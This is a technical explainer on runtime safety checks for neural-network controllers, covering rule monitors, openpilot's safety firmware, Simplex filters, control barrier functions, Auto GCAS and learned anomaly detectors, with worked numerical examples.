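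| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air, °C | 236 | 243 | 247 | 245 | 238 | 241 | 239 |
| 240 − *T* | 4 | −3 | −7 | −5 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The window from minute 0 to minute 3 contains 4, −3, −7 and −5, so its largest value is 4. The windows that start at minutes 1, 2 and 3 each have a largest value of 2. The robustness is the smallest of these four results, which is 2 degrees. The record satisfies the rule, and would still satisfy it if every reading were wrong by up to 2 degrees. If the air at minute 4 had been 241 instead of 238, the robustness would have been −1, and a negative robustness means that the record breaks the rule.

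A detector can use the negative of the robustness as its score. It then raises an alarm when the oven breaks the rule if the threshold is 0, or when less than one degree of margin remains if the threshold is −1.

While the oven is running, the readings for the next three minutes aren't available yet, so the detector has to check instead whether the air was at or below 240 at some point in the last three minutes. The alarm can then come no sooner than three minutes after the air first exceeds 240. A faster computer can't shorten this delay, because the rule itself causes it.

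Rules over time can also catch a machine that does too little. For example, F[0,20] (*T* ≥ 150) requires the air to reach 150 °C within twenty minutes of the start. When rules are joined with "and", the combined robustness value is the smallest of their individual values. If one value is in degrees and another in seconds, the designer must first put them on a common scale, and the choice of scale determines which rule dominates the score.

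### Clipping, blocking and raising an alarm

When a command breaks a rule, the check can clip it to the nearest permitted value, block it so that nothing reaches the machine, or let it through and raise an alarm.

Suppose the air is too hot and the network outputs 10 to cool the oven quickly, which is below the lower limit of 20. Clipping raises the command to 20, which switches the element off as intended. If the check instead blocks the command and the power switch holds its last setting, the element stays at 380. Blocking is safe only if the machine does something safe when no command arrives.

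Clipping can also hide a fault, because a network that outputs 5,000 degrees for an hour looks the same after clipping as one that outputs 400. Autoware.Auto's *Limits Class Template Reference*, part of the documentation for an open-source self-driving system, describes a function that avoids this by returning a warning when it clips a value that was past the limit by more than a set amount. With that amount at 20 degrees, the oven would clip both 405 and 430 to 400 but give a warning only for 430.

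Clipping is less suitable when several commands jointly determine a movement. If a robot arm's network outputs 2 radians per second for the shoulder and 1 for the elbow, and each joint has a limit of 1, clipping gives 1 and 1. The arm then moves in a different direction and might hit a shelf. Halving both speeds keeps their proportion, so the arm starts off in the intended direction at half the speed.

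A driving plan has many more numbers that depend on each other. *PILOT* (Pulver, Eiras and colleagues, 2020) passes the network's plan to an optimiser, a program that searches for the best plan that satisfies a list of inequalities. These limit speed, steering and acceleration and how fast they change, and keep the car on the drivable surface and clear of other road users. The search starts from the network's plan, which saves time. In one simulated scene it took 44 milliseconds on average, compared with 175 for the planner that the network had learned to imitate. Pulver and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, and its collision rule depends on predictions of where other road users will go.

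### The openpilot safety firmware

openpilot applies much simpler rules, but it does so in cars on public roads. A neural network plans the driving. With *openpilot 0.11* (2026), comma.ai began to train that network entirely in a simulator that is itself a neural network. Other software converts the plan into steering and acceleration commands and sends them as messages over the CAN bus, the wiring through which a car's computers communicate.

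The messages first have to pass through the panda, a small board with its own processor. comma.ai publishes the board's safety firmware code in its official repository, *opendbc*. The board powers up in a silent mode, in which it can't send anything. The software then has to select the safety mode for the particular car.

Most of the rules depend on a variable called `controls_allowed`, which corresponds to *c*(*t*) in the oven example. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an early post on comma.ai's blog, explains that turning on cruise control sets the variable to true and cancelling cruise control sets it to false. Pressing the brake must always set it to false immediately.

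Suppose the network is steering left when the driver brakes. The car reports the pedal press on the CAN bus, and the firmware sets `controls_allowed` to false and blocks any further steering commands from the network. Letting go of the brake doesn't restore permission, so the driver has to turn cruise control on again.

Pressing the accelerator pedal originally cancelled permission too. Later, comma.ai added a setting that lets drivers press it without switching openpilot off. With that setting on, the firmware blocks openpilot's speed commands while the pedal is down.

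Some Hyundai cars need a rule that takes earlier readings into account. *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common*, a test file from 2024, requires the firmware to start allowing steering commands only if cruise control comes on and the driver has pressed a suitable button within the last eight button readings.

For Toyotas that accept steering torque as a command, openpilot's 2024 code contains these limits:

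| Kind of rule | Limit |
|---|---|
| Range of steering torque | −1,500 to 1,500 units |
| Rate, increasing torque | 10 or 15 units per message, depending on how openpilot tunes the car |
| Rate, decreasing torque | 25 units per message |
| Agreement | command at most 350 units beyond the motor's actual torque |
| Range of acceleration | −3.5 to 2.0 m/s² |

openpilot sends 100 of these steering messages a second. At 15 units per message, the torque takes one second to go from zero to its maximum, and at 25 units it takes 0.6 seconds to return. If the torque is 600 and the network suddenly asks for 1,500, the next message can contain at most 615.

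The agreement rule matters when the motor doesn't follow the command. If the power steering cuts out briefly and the motor produces no torque, the rule limits the command to 350 units, so the wheel gets a moderate pull when the motor recovers instead of a sudden 1,500 units.

An older safety document, *openpilot Safety*, gives the same limits of 1,500 and 350, and a minimum of 1.5 seconds to reach full torque. Both the driving software and the board enforced these limits, and Toyota's power steering ignored commands outside the range. The acceleration limits were narrower then, at about −2.9 to 1.5 m/s².

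The driving software clips a command that is too large before sending it, and the firmware blocks any message that still exceeds a limit. On Fords, the 2024 firmware allowed slightly faster changes in steering than the driving software did, to avoid blocking commands by mistake. A blocked message should therefore be rare and point to a bug in the driving software.

A limit of −3.5 m/s² rules out emergency braking. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 129 m to stop at that rate, about twice as far as at 7 m/s². openpilot leaves hard braking to the driver and the car's own emergency system. On Fords, the firmware also blocks any message that would stop that system from braking.

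Some cars take steering commands as an angle instead of a torque, and the safe angle depends on speed. comma.ai redesigned its angle check for Teslas to allow the same maximum sideways acceleration and jerk at every speed (*openpilot 0.9.9*, June 2025). It planned to do the same for Toyotas, Fords and Nissans that are steered by angle, so the 2024 angle limits for those cars may be out of date.

### How comma.ai tests the firmware

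According to *opendbc*, every change to the firmware has to pass automatic tests. One program searches the code for common errors and violations of MISRA C, a set of rules for writing safety-related software in C. Unit tests, which run small parts of the program on prepared inputs, cover each supported variant of each car and together have to execute every line of the safety code. According to *Safety*, comma.ai also tests openpilot in simulation, on the actual hardware and in cars before each release.

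Ford cars report their speed from two sources, and the firmware should withdraw permission if the two differ by more than 2 m/s. A 2024 unit test checked this rule at 80 speeds with 100 differences each, for a total of 8,000 combinations. comma.ai has since realised that it doesn't need so many. Its safety checks compare a number with a threshold, so the useful cases are just below and just above the threshold. Testing only near the thresholds cut the time for the safety tests by 31%, according to *openpilot 0.11*.

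comma.ai also tests the tests. In mutation testing, a program deliberately inserts a small error into the code, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they have a gap. This used to take 45 minutes, and comma.ai's own replacement for the tool takes 30 seconds, so developers can run it after every change.

In October 2024, for example, chrispypatt proposed adding speed control for newer Toyotas that receive the acceleration command in a second, separate message (*Toyota*, 2024). The mutation tests failed. A reviewer later asked for a better test design, including a test that the firmware blocks any acceleration command in the old message. The project accepted the change in September 2025. Changes to safety code normally need a review by comma.ai, but the company waived it here because the feature was available only in debugging versions.

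These tests show that the code enforces the rule as written, but not that the rule is right. If 1,500 units of torque were too much for some Toyota, every test would still pass. Finding such an error takes trials in the car, and *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* reports that comma.ai injected commands into cars before it wrote the limits.

The same post claims that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network. The firmware applies the same limits whatever the network outputs, so comma.ai can replace the network without weakening them. But the claim relies on two conditions. The first is that the driver is paying attention. The software that monitors this runs on the main device, where the firmware doesn't protect it, and comma.ai tells people who modify openpilot not to change it.

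Second, it must be safe for openpilot to stop acting. This is true only if the driver takes over quickly, although according to the post, "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a driver-assistance system. Suppose the firmware blocks the steering at 30 m/s in a bend with a radius of 400 m, and the wheels straighten at once. Relative to the lane, the car accelerates sideways at 30²/400 = 2.25 m/s² and crosses the 0.85 m of space beside it in about 0.9 seconds.

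### What the rules miss

The firmware has no camera. If the network mistakes a parked lorry for open road and steers gently towards it, the torque, its rate of change and the acceleration can all stay within their limits, because the same command would be fine on an empty road. Tighter limits don't solve this and, as with the fallen ladder, could block the swerve that avoids the lorry.

A rule can also fail because a sensor gives it a wrong reading. comma.ai warns about this when discussing a dangerous modification that some people have tried. Power steering provides far more torque at parking speeds, so to get that torque on a motorway, they send the steering unit a false speed of 5 mph. An outside check on how fast the wheel turns could be added for safety, but it would need the car's steering-angle sensor, which comma.ai says isn't designed for safety-critical use and can fail in countless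 ways. If the sensor's reading freezes, the check calculates that the wheel isn't turning, however fast it is really moving.

A wrong speed reading can loosen a limit in the same way. The 2024 code for angle-steered Toyotas allowed a sideways jerk of about 2 m/s³ at 75 mph. According to a comment in the code, the low-speed limits would allow about 4 m/s³ at that speed. Comparing two sources, as the Ford firmware does, catches a single bad reading but doesn't help if both are wrong in the same way, for example if a large frozen dish touches both of the oven's air probes.

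Slow drift is harder to catch. A car that moves sideways at a steady 0.1 m/s has no sideways acceleration or jerk, but it crosses the 0.85 m to the lane marking in 8.5 seconds. An oven command that rises by one degree a minute goes from 260 to 300 degrees in forty minutes, which burns the bread without coming near the limit of 400 degrees or the rate limit of 20 degrees a second.

A designer can write a rule for drift by adding up small deviations:

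*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *u*(*t*) − 260 − 10).

Here 260 is the expected command and 10 is the deviation the designer is willing to ignore. If the command stays at 275, *S* grows by 5 every second and passes an alarm level of 600 after two minutes. But the rule works only if 260 is the right command for this loaf at this stage of baking. A dish that needs 275 sets off the same alarm. A person can write down the expected command for a few recipes, but not for every dish someone might cook.

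Despite these gaps, hand-written rules have several advantages. Each check takes only a few comparisons, so it can run on a cheap processor. Anyone who can read the code can see that the limit is 1,500 and argue that it should be 1,200. Testers also know where to look for errors because the rules' boundaries are known, whereas a learned detector's boundaries are not listed anywhere and can move when it is retrained.

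Some of the gaps come from missing information and don't show that rules are the wrong method. If the firmware received the distance to the car ahead, comma.ai could add a rule against accelerating when that distance is short. But the rule would depend on the radar, and comma.ai would have to decide what the firmware should do when the radar reports a car that isn't there.

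## Checks that predict where a command will take the machine

A command can be within every fixed limit on range and rate and still make an accident unavoidable. A predictive check uses a model of the machine to compute where the command would take it, and rejects the command if the machine could no longer stay within its bounds from there.

### A cart in front of a wall

In an invented example, a cart is rolling towards a wall at 2.0 m/s. The wall is 1.2 m away, and the brakes can slow the cart by at most 2 m/s². A neural controller outputs an acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s² ten times a second. The operating bound is that the cart must not hit the wall.

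The network outputs +1 m/s². In the next 0.1 seconds the cart speeds up to 2.1 m/s and covers 2.0 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.205 m, which leaves 0.995 m to the wall. Stopping from speed *v* with braking *b* takes a distance of *v*² / (2*b*), which here is 2.1² / 4 ≈ 1.10 m. Even if the cart brakes at full force from then on, it hits the wall at about 0.66 m/s.

The speed and acceleration were in range throughout. A rule that only checked whether the distance had reached zero would raise its alarm at the impact, about 0.8 seconds after the network issued the command that caused it.

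If the network outputs 0 instead, the cart is 1.0 m from the wall after 0.1 seconds, still moving at 2.0 m/s, and needs exactly 1.0 m to stop, so the command just passes. From then on, only full braking passes, which is why a real check would add a margin.

The check has to determine whether the cart could still avoid the wall after the command, which depends on what would take over from the network. Predicting the network's own path a short way ahead is not enough. If the cart held its speed for half a second, it would not yet have hit anything, but it would be 0.2 m from the wall and far too close to stop.

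### The Simplex architecture

The fallback is whatever takes over after an alarm. For the cart, it is a short program that brakes at full force. The Simplex architecture pairs a complicated controller with a simple fallback. The complicated controller does the job well, but nobody can prove that it is safe, so it is backed by a fallback that engineers can analyse, even though the fallback does the job badly or not at all. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) credits the architecture to Seto and colleagues and to Lui Sha, who described it in the 2001 article *Using simplicity to control complexity*.

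Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give a tutorial on the architecture. Besides the machine itself, it has four parts:

- the primary controller, here the neural network;
- the backup controller, which is the fallback;
- a monitor that looks for coming violations;
- decision logic that sends either the network's command or the fallback's to the machine.

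The monitor has to distinguish between states that are allowed now and states that are safe. A state is safe only if the machine can stay within its bounds from then on. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't safe because no controller can prevent the crash.

Hobbs and colleagues establish this with a finite calculation by using an invariant set, which is a set of states that the machine never leaves while the fallback is in control. Standing still in front of the wall is an invariant set for the cart because the brakes hold it there. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its invariant set might be a holding circle at a safe height. A spacecraft's might be a safe orbit on which it coasts.

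Their simulation-based filter does the following on each turn of the loop:

1. Compute the state of the machine after the network's command has acted for one step.
2. From that state, simulate the fallback for a fixed number of steps.
3. Check that every simulated state is allowed.
4. Check that the last simulated state lies in an invariant set of allowed states.
5. If both checks pass, send the network's command. Otherwise send the fallback's command.

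For the cart, the simulated braking gives these distances to the wall, in metres:

| Seconds of braking | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a command of +1 | 0.995 | 0.615 | 0.315 | 0.095 | −0.045 | −0.105 |
| After a command of 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

A negative distance means the cart has hit the wall, so the filter rejects +1. The filter accepts 0 because the cart then stops just as it reaches the wall.

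The check on the last state matters when the simulation is short. If it covered only 0.6 seconds, every distance in both rows would be positive, so +1 would pass without this check, even though the cart would still be moving at 0.9 m/s with less than 10 cm to go.

This filter protects the cart whatever the network outputs. Suppose the fallback can save the cart from its present state. If the next command passes the check, the fallback can also save the cart from the state that follows. If the command fails, the fallback takes over immediately. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The argument doesn't depend on the network, so its makers can retrain it without repeating the analysis. It assumes that the cart starts in a safe state and that the model is right. It also has a small gap, because a simulation in steps could miss a violation between two of them, but shorter steps or a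 margin can close it.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the fallback doesn't have to find a safe path at every step, because the machine can otherwise follow the last path that passed the checks. Designers can therefore use a complicated program, or even another neural network, to propose escape paths, as long as the checks on each path are sound.

A machine as simple as the cart doesn't need the simulation at all. If *d* is the distance to the wall, the cart can stop in time when *v*² / 4 ≤ *d*, or equivalently when

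*h* = 4*d* − *v*² ≥ 0.

The region-based version of the filter computes the state after one step and checks the sign of *h*. The command of +1 gives 4 × 0.995 − 2.1² = −0.43 and fails, while the command of 0 gives exactly 0 and passes. A person could write this inequality into firmware like any other rule, but it comes from a model of how the cart moves.

Working out the whole safe region in advance is often impractical for a machine with many moving parts. Simulation needs to compute only one path at a time, and it adapts easily to a changed environment. Moving the wall, for example, changes only one number in the simulation. But prediction errors tend to grow with the length of the simulation. Designers can combine the two approaches by working out an invariant set beforehand and checking that the simulated path reaches it. A larger set allows a shorter simulation.

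In the hypothetical oven, the fallback is to switch the element off. The invariant set consists of states in which the air is within its limit and the element is no hotter than the air, so the air can't warm any further. The 250 °C limit included a fixed margin of 7 degrees because the element can keep warming the air after it switches off. A predictive check could instead calculate every second how much the air would still warm. The rise might be 7 degrees when the element is at 400 °C but only 1 degree at 260 °C. The maker could then raise the air limit to 257 °C, and the check would cut the heat early only when the element was very hot.

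### Correcting a command gradually

A Simplex filter either leaves the cart's command alone or brakes at full force, which would be unpleasant for a passenger. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. It is a function *h* of the machine's state *x* that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, give the condition that a command *u* has to satisfy, which is essentially

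*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes under the command, and *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe region, *h* is large, so the condition allows it to fall quickly. At the edge, *h* is zero and the condition does not allow it to fall. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter sends the one closest to the network's command.

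The cart already has a suitable function, *h* = 4*d* − *v*². The distance shrinks at the rate *v* and the speed changes at the rate *u*, so *ḣ* = −4*v* − 2*vu*. With *α*(*h*) = 5*h*, solving the condition for *u* gives

*u* ≤ −2 + 5(4*d* − *v*²) / (2*v*).

At a speed of 2 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 3 m/s² (more than the cart can do) |
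| 1.6 m | 1 m/s² |
| 1.4 m | 0 |
| 1.2 m | −1 m/s² |
| 1.0 m | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

At 1.6 m, the network's command of +1 just passes. At 1.2 m, the filter changes it to −1, so the cart brakes at half force. The factor of 5 determines how early the filter acts. A factor of 10 would allow a command of 0 at 1.2 m, as the Simplex filter does, while a smaller factor would slow the cart earlier and more gently.

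The method depends on finding a good *h*. It might seem simpler to use the distance itself, *h* = *d*. But then *ḣ* = −*v*, which doesn't contain the command, so the condition places no limit on it. Ravaioli and colleagues handle such cases by applying the condition again to its own left-hand side. If the factor is 2 both times, the limit for the cart at 1.2 m becomes

*u* ≤ −2*v* + 2(2*d* − *v*) = −4 + 0.8 = −3.2 m/s².

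The cart can't brake that hard, so no available command satisfies the condition, even though the cart could still stop. The first *h* avoids this problem because it accounts for the strength of the brakes.

Ravaioli and colleagues provide software that calculates the derivatives automatically, but the user still has to supply the model and a suitable *h*. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) write in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that finding a valid *h* remains an open problem for a complicated machine whose commands have limits. They also object that such filters can make commands switch rapidly back and forth near the boundary.

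### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best-known predictive check in service is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a simulation-based Simplex filter with a pilot as the primary controller. It is designed to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of F-16 aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

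The fallback is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g. While the pilot flies, the system uses navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a stored terrain map to predict the path this manoeuvre would take. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g and the F-16 went into a dive. It fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

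Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably from an earlier count. Both organisations helped develop the system. The F-35 received it in 2019, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows a technician working on its F-16 components in March 2026.

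The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The count of saves can't confirm that figure, because it doesn't include crashes that the system failed to prevent. But the saves do show that a predictive check can work for years on hundreds of aircraft and prevent crashes.

Some of this evidence carries over to neural controllers, because the filter works the same way whatever produces the commands. But the task is unusually favourable. Mountains don't move, so a stored map is enough, whereas a check for a car would have to predict what pedestrians will do. A trained pilot also rarely triggers the fallback, while a poor network might trigger it several times an hour.

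The developers ranked doing no harm as their first requirement, not interfering as their second and preventing collisions as their third. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and also if the aircraft is too slow to complete the manoeuvre or a part the system depends on has failed. Pilots can also interrupt the manoeuvre or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of requirements was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

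To find out when a pull-up counts as unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and begin to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system can act without interfering.

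### Allowing for measurement error

The calculations for the cart assumed exact values of speed and distance, but suppose the sensors can be wrong by 0.05 m and 0.05 m/s. When they read 1.2 m and 2.0 m/s, the cart may really be 1.15 m from the wall and moving at 2.05 m/s. After a command of 0, it would then have 0.945 m left and need 1.05 m to stop. Even a command of −1 would leave too little room, by less than a millimetre. A check that allows for these errors must therefore make the cart brake at more than half force, although the readings alone would let it coast.

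An interval observer tracks such errors while the machine runs. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity instead of a single estimate. At each step, it uses the model to move both bounds forward and corrects them with the new measurement, allowing for the worst disturbance and sensor noise that the designer considers possible. If the initial bounds contain the true state and the disturbance and noise stay within these limits, the bounds contain the true state at every later step too.

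*Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems* (Lan, 2023) tested this in a simulation in which a small neural network kept one car at a distance behind another. The observer predicted the gap 0.05 seconds ahead. If the lower bound of the prediction fell to 5 m or less, the observer raised an alert and the rear car braked at 3 m/s². The cars crashed without the alerts, but not when the alerts made the rear car brake at about 21, 66 and 69 seconds.

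This check is weaker than a Simplex filter because it predicts only one step and doesn't calculate whether the braking will be enough. With braking at 3 m/s², a gap of 5 m is enough only if the car is closing at less than √(2 × 3 × 5) ≈ 5.5 m/s, assuming the car in front keeps a steady speed. On a motorway, a car can approach the end of a queue several times faster than that.

Lan also used the observer to detect false data. The car in front sent its position, speed and acceleration by radio, and Lan added errors to each of them in turn:

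| Data with the error | Errors that the observer detected | Errors that it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 m | none |
| Speed | 0.12 and 0.2 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| Acceleration | none | 1, 2 and −3 m/s² |

A reading counts as faulty when it lies outside the predicted interval. For acceleration, the interval was −3 to 2 m/s², the car's full range, so even readings with the largest errors fell inside it. The good results for position depend on very accurate sensors. Lan assumed noise of at most 0.001, or one millimetre for a position, which is far less than the noise in an ordinary car's radar or satellite positioning. Larger noise would widen the intervals and hide larger errors.

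### Checking a learned certificate during operation

A good *h* is hard to derive by hand, so researchers often train a neural network to serve as one, called a neural certificate. If the network satisfies the barrier condition in every state where the condition applies, it proves that the machine is safe, but training alone doesn't ensure that the condition holds in all those states.

Checking a certificate completely before use can take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, ran an existing verification program on certificates of different sizes. The program took 50 seconds to check one with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four layers. It hadn't finished checking one with eight layers of 16 neurons after two hours. It showed that a sixteen-layer certificate was wrong within about 6 seconds, since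 that takes only a single counterexample.

Henzinger and colleagues propose checking only the states the machine could reach soon. On every turn, their monitor computes a region that contains every state the machine could reach from its present state within the look-ahead time. This requires the limits on the commands but no access to the controller. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor waits for the next turn. Otherwise, it finds the nearby edge of the certificate's safe region and tests the condition there. This is fast because these certificates use a type of neuron that divides the space of states into pieces, and within each piece the condition reduces to a set of linear inequalities.

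The monitor also has to allow for its own computing time. Each verdict must stay valid until the next one is ready, so the look-ahead has to cover the time the fallback needs plus two loop cycles. If the cart needs 1.0 second to stop and each cycle takes 0.1 seconds, the look-ahead must be at least 1.2 seconds.

The test simulated one satellite approaching another from 323 random starting points, with a new command every 0.1 seconds. The monitor gave no warnings for the two smaller certificates, which had passed the complete check. For the faulty sixteen-layer certificate, it gave warnings in 5 of the 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per turn on average.

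A warning in this test means that the certificate is wrong somewhere within reach, not that the satellites were about to collide. Henzinger and colleagues note that even an incorrect certificate may be good enough in part of the space, so some of the 181 runs might have ended well without intervention. A monitor with a long look-ahead would have interrupted them anyway. With a short look-ahead, a warning can come too late if the satellite is close to the edge of the safe region.

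### When the fallback is weak

A Simplex filter can accept a command only if the fallback could recover from the result. A weak fallback therefore restricts the network even when the network performs well. If the cart's fallback could brake at only 1 m/s², it would need 2 m to stop from 2 m/s. The filter would then take over twice as far from the wall, and would rarely let the network park close to it, even if the network was good at doing so.

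The choice of fallback manoeuvre also affects which commands a filter accepts. In the example of the ladder on the road, a filter that could only fall back on braking in the lane would reject the swerve that avoids the ladder. A filter can instead have several fallbacks and accept a command if any of them works. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a related Air Force system for avoiding collisions between aircraft considers nine manoeuvres.

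A filter is also more cautious than necessary when it has to prepare for every condition at once. Suppose the cart can brake at 2 m/s² on a dry floor but only at 1 m/s² on a wet one. A filter with no information about the floor must always allow 2 m for stopping. If a sensor reliably showed that the floor was dry, the filter could allow 1 m.

Jäger and colleagues applied this idea to a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of a planned path. How sharply the path bends partly determines whether the robot's fallback can bring it back. They divided the possible bends into narrow ranges and calculated in advance the states from which the fallback is certain to recover in each range. This took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. While driving, the robot estimates the bend ahead and uses only the results for the ranges that apply, which gives a larger safe region than one that has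 to hold for every bend.

The robot could also choose between two fallbacks, a slower one that recovers from more states and a faster one that returns to the path sooner. In an idealised simulation, Jäger and colleagues reversed the robot's turning commands for three seconds. Across 1,000 runs for each of four set-ups, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path. With both fallbacks, it was on average 0.44 m off the path when the filter took over, compared with 0.41 m or 0.39 m with only one. This is a small gain. The driving tests don't separately measure how much the information about bends contributed.

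The results were much worse on the real robot. In the idealised simulation, the filter had needed to predict the effect of a command only one step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead before checking whether a fallback could recover. On the real robot, Jäger and colleagues tried longer predictions with each fallback alone and with both:

| How far ahead the filter predicted | Largest distance from the path in any set-up |
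|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.4 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 2.3 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 1.1 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.7 m |

The calculations assumed that the robot turns and changes speed exactly as commanded, but the real robot's wheels slip and its motors take time to respond. In a more realistic simulator that included wheel slip, 10 steps had been enough, but the real robot stayed within 1 m in every set-up only with 15. Predicting further ahead compensates for errors in the model by giving the fallback control earlier, which removes some of the freedom gained from the larger safe region. Because the number of steps came from trial and error, the proof no longer covers the actual robot.

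Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network drive the robot around an urban test track, with the filter predicting 12 steps ahead. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path, and the filter took over for about a second per run. These results are encouraging, but three runs on one track provide little evidence about rare failures.

### Computing time

A check has to finish before the machine needs its next command. Jäger and colleagues did most of the calculation beforehand, so their filter took only 0.028 milliseconds on average, out of the 50 available. The slowest of nearly 82,000 decisions took 4.13 milliseconds. That was still fast enough, but it was almost 150 times the average, so a low average doesn't prove that a check will always finish in time. A designer also has to decide what happens when a check is late, and the cautious choice is to treat a late result as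 a rejection.

Calculating everything while the machine runs takes more computation. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, simulated a small wheeled robot whose neural controller had learned to drive through a space without obstacles, then added obstacles. Every 0.2 seconds, a program computed a region containing all the positions the network could steer the robot into. If the region touched an obstacle, a hand-written avoidance program took over. This worked when the calculation looked 10 steps ahead, but looking 15 steps ahead took 0.26 seconds, longer than the interval between checks.

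Looking further ahead also made the robot more cautious. The computed region has to be slightly too large at each step to be certain of containing the true path, and the excess adds up. The avoidance program was in control 27% of the time with 10 steps and 32% with 30. This check predicts the network's path, whereas a Simplex filter predicts the fallback's. Yang and colleagues assume that the avoidance program can always get the robot past the obstacle. As the example of the cart shows, a path can be clear for the next half second when it is already too late to stop.

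### Wrong models and wrong readings

Every predictive check relies on its model. Suppose the cart's brakes have worn and now provide only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2. The filter still accepts the command of 0, after which the cart has 1.0 m left but needs 1.33 m to stop. It hits the wall at 1 m/s, although the filter worked as designed. A designer can guard against this by assuming weaker brakes, but the cart then has to stay further from the wall even when its brakes are new.

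A prediction also starts from the measured state, so any error in the measurement carries over to the prediction. In the frozen dish example, a predictive check that used the same probe would accept the command of 300 °C. In an aircraft, such an error could make the fallback dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a faulty navigation system could cause Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, which is why the system monitors its inputs and must not act when they fail. Corrupted measurements can also make it impossible to tell whether the condition for switching to the fallback is met.

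Commands are also harder to check on machines that work from camera images. The cart's filter needs two numbers, but a household robot's filter would need the positions of people, furniture and fragile objects. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still propose a Simplex architecture as the final safeguard for robots and vehicles that use large general-purpose AI models. They want the software that interprets the images to produce an explicit description of the scene, with a stated uncertainty for each object, so that a check can use it in its calculations. That software is normally a neural network too, and if it fails to detect a child on the floor, the filter predicts a clear path and accepts the command.

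## Learned detectors and what they measure

Rule checks and predictive checks compare a quantity, such as a torque or a distance, with a limit, but some tasks have no such quantity. For example, a towel-folding robot works from camera images, and nobody can write an inequality that separates images of a towel it will fold from images of a towel it will drop. A learned detector instead derives its condition from recordings.

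### Unfamiliar inputs

Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, sort detectors by whether they read a network's inputs, its internal values or its outputs. They tested input monitoring on a network that Renault developed to judge photos of welds on car axles. The network becomes unreliable when a photo is too dark, too bright or blurred, so they measured how much the photos could change before its performance dropped, and wrote rules that raise an alarm when a photo exceeds those limits. An independent laboratory tried the rules on 11,000 photos. The rules flagged 90% to 100% of the clearly degraded photos, depending on the type of degradation, but 21% to 32% of the alarms were for photos with little or nothing wrong.

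These rules cover only the defects that somebody thought of, but an autoencoder doesn't need a list of defects. This network compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. It is trained on normal data until the reconstruction is close to the original. The few numbers can't hold every detail, so the network has to rely on regularities in the normal data, and it reconstructs inputs poorly when they lack those regularities. The score is the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared difference between the input and its reconstruction.

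Suppose the hypothetical oven has two air thermometers that normally show almost the same temperature. An autoencoder that can keep only one number would learn to keep their average and output it for both. For readings of 249 and 247 °C, it outputs 248 twice, so the squared error for each reading is 1. If a frozen dish cools one probe and the readings are 249 and 215, it outputs 232 twice, and the squared error rises to 289. This happens without anyone writing a rule that the thermometers should agree. But readings of 500 and 500 give an error of zero, because they follow the same pattern as the normal data.

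SelfOracle, the detector in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), was an early use of reconstruction error in driving. It reconstructs the images from a car's front camera and raises an alarm when the error is too large. In tests, signs of trouble appeared in the images as early as six seconds before the car misbehaved. The paper advises caution about this result because the disturbances added to the test tracks grew smoothly, which gave SelfOracle time to detect them.

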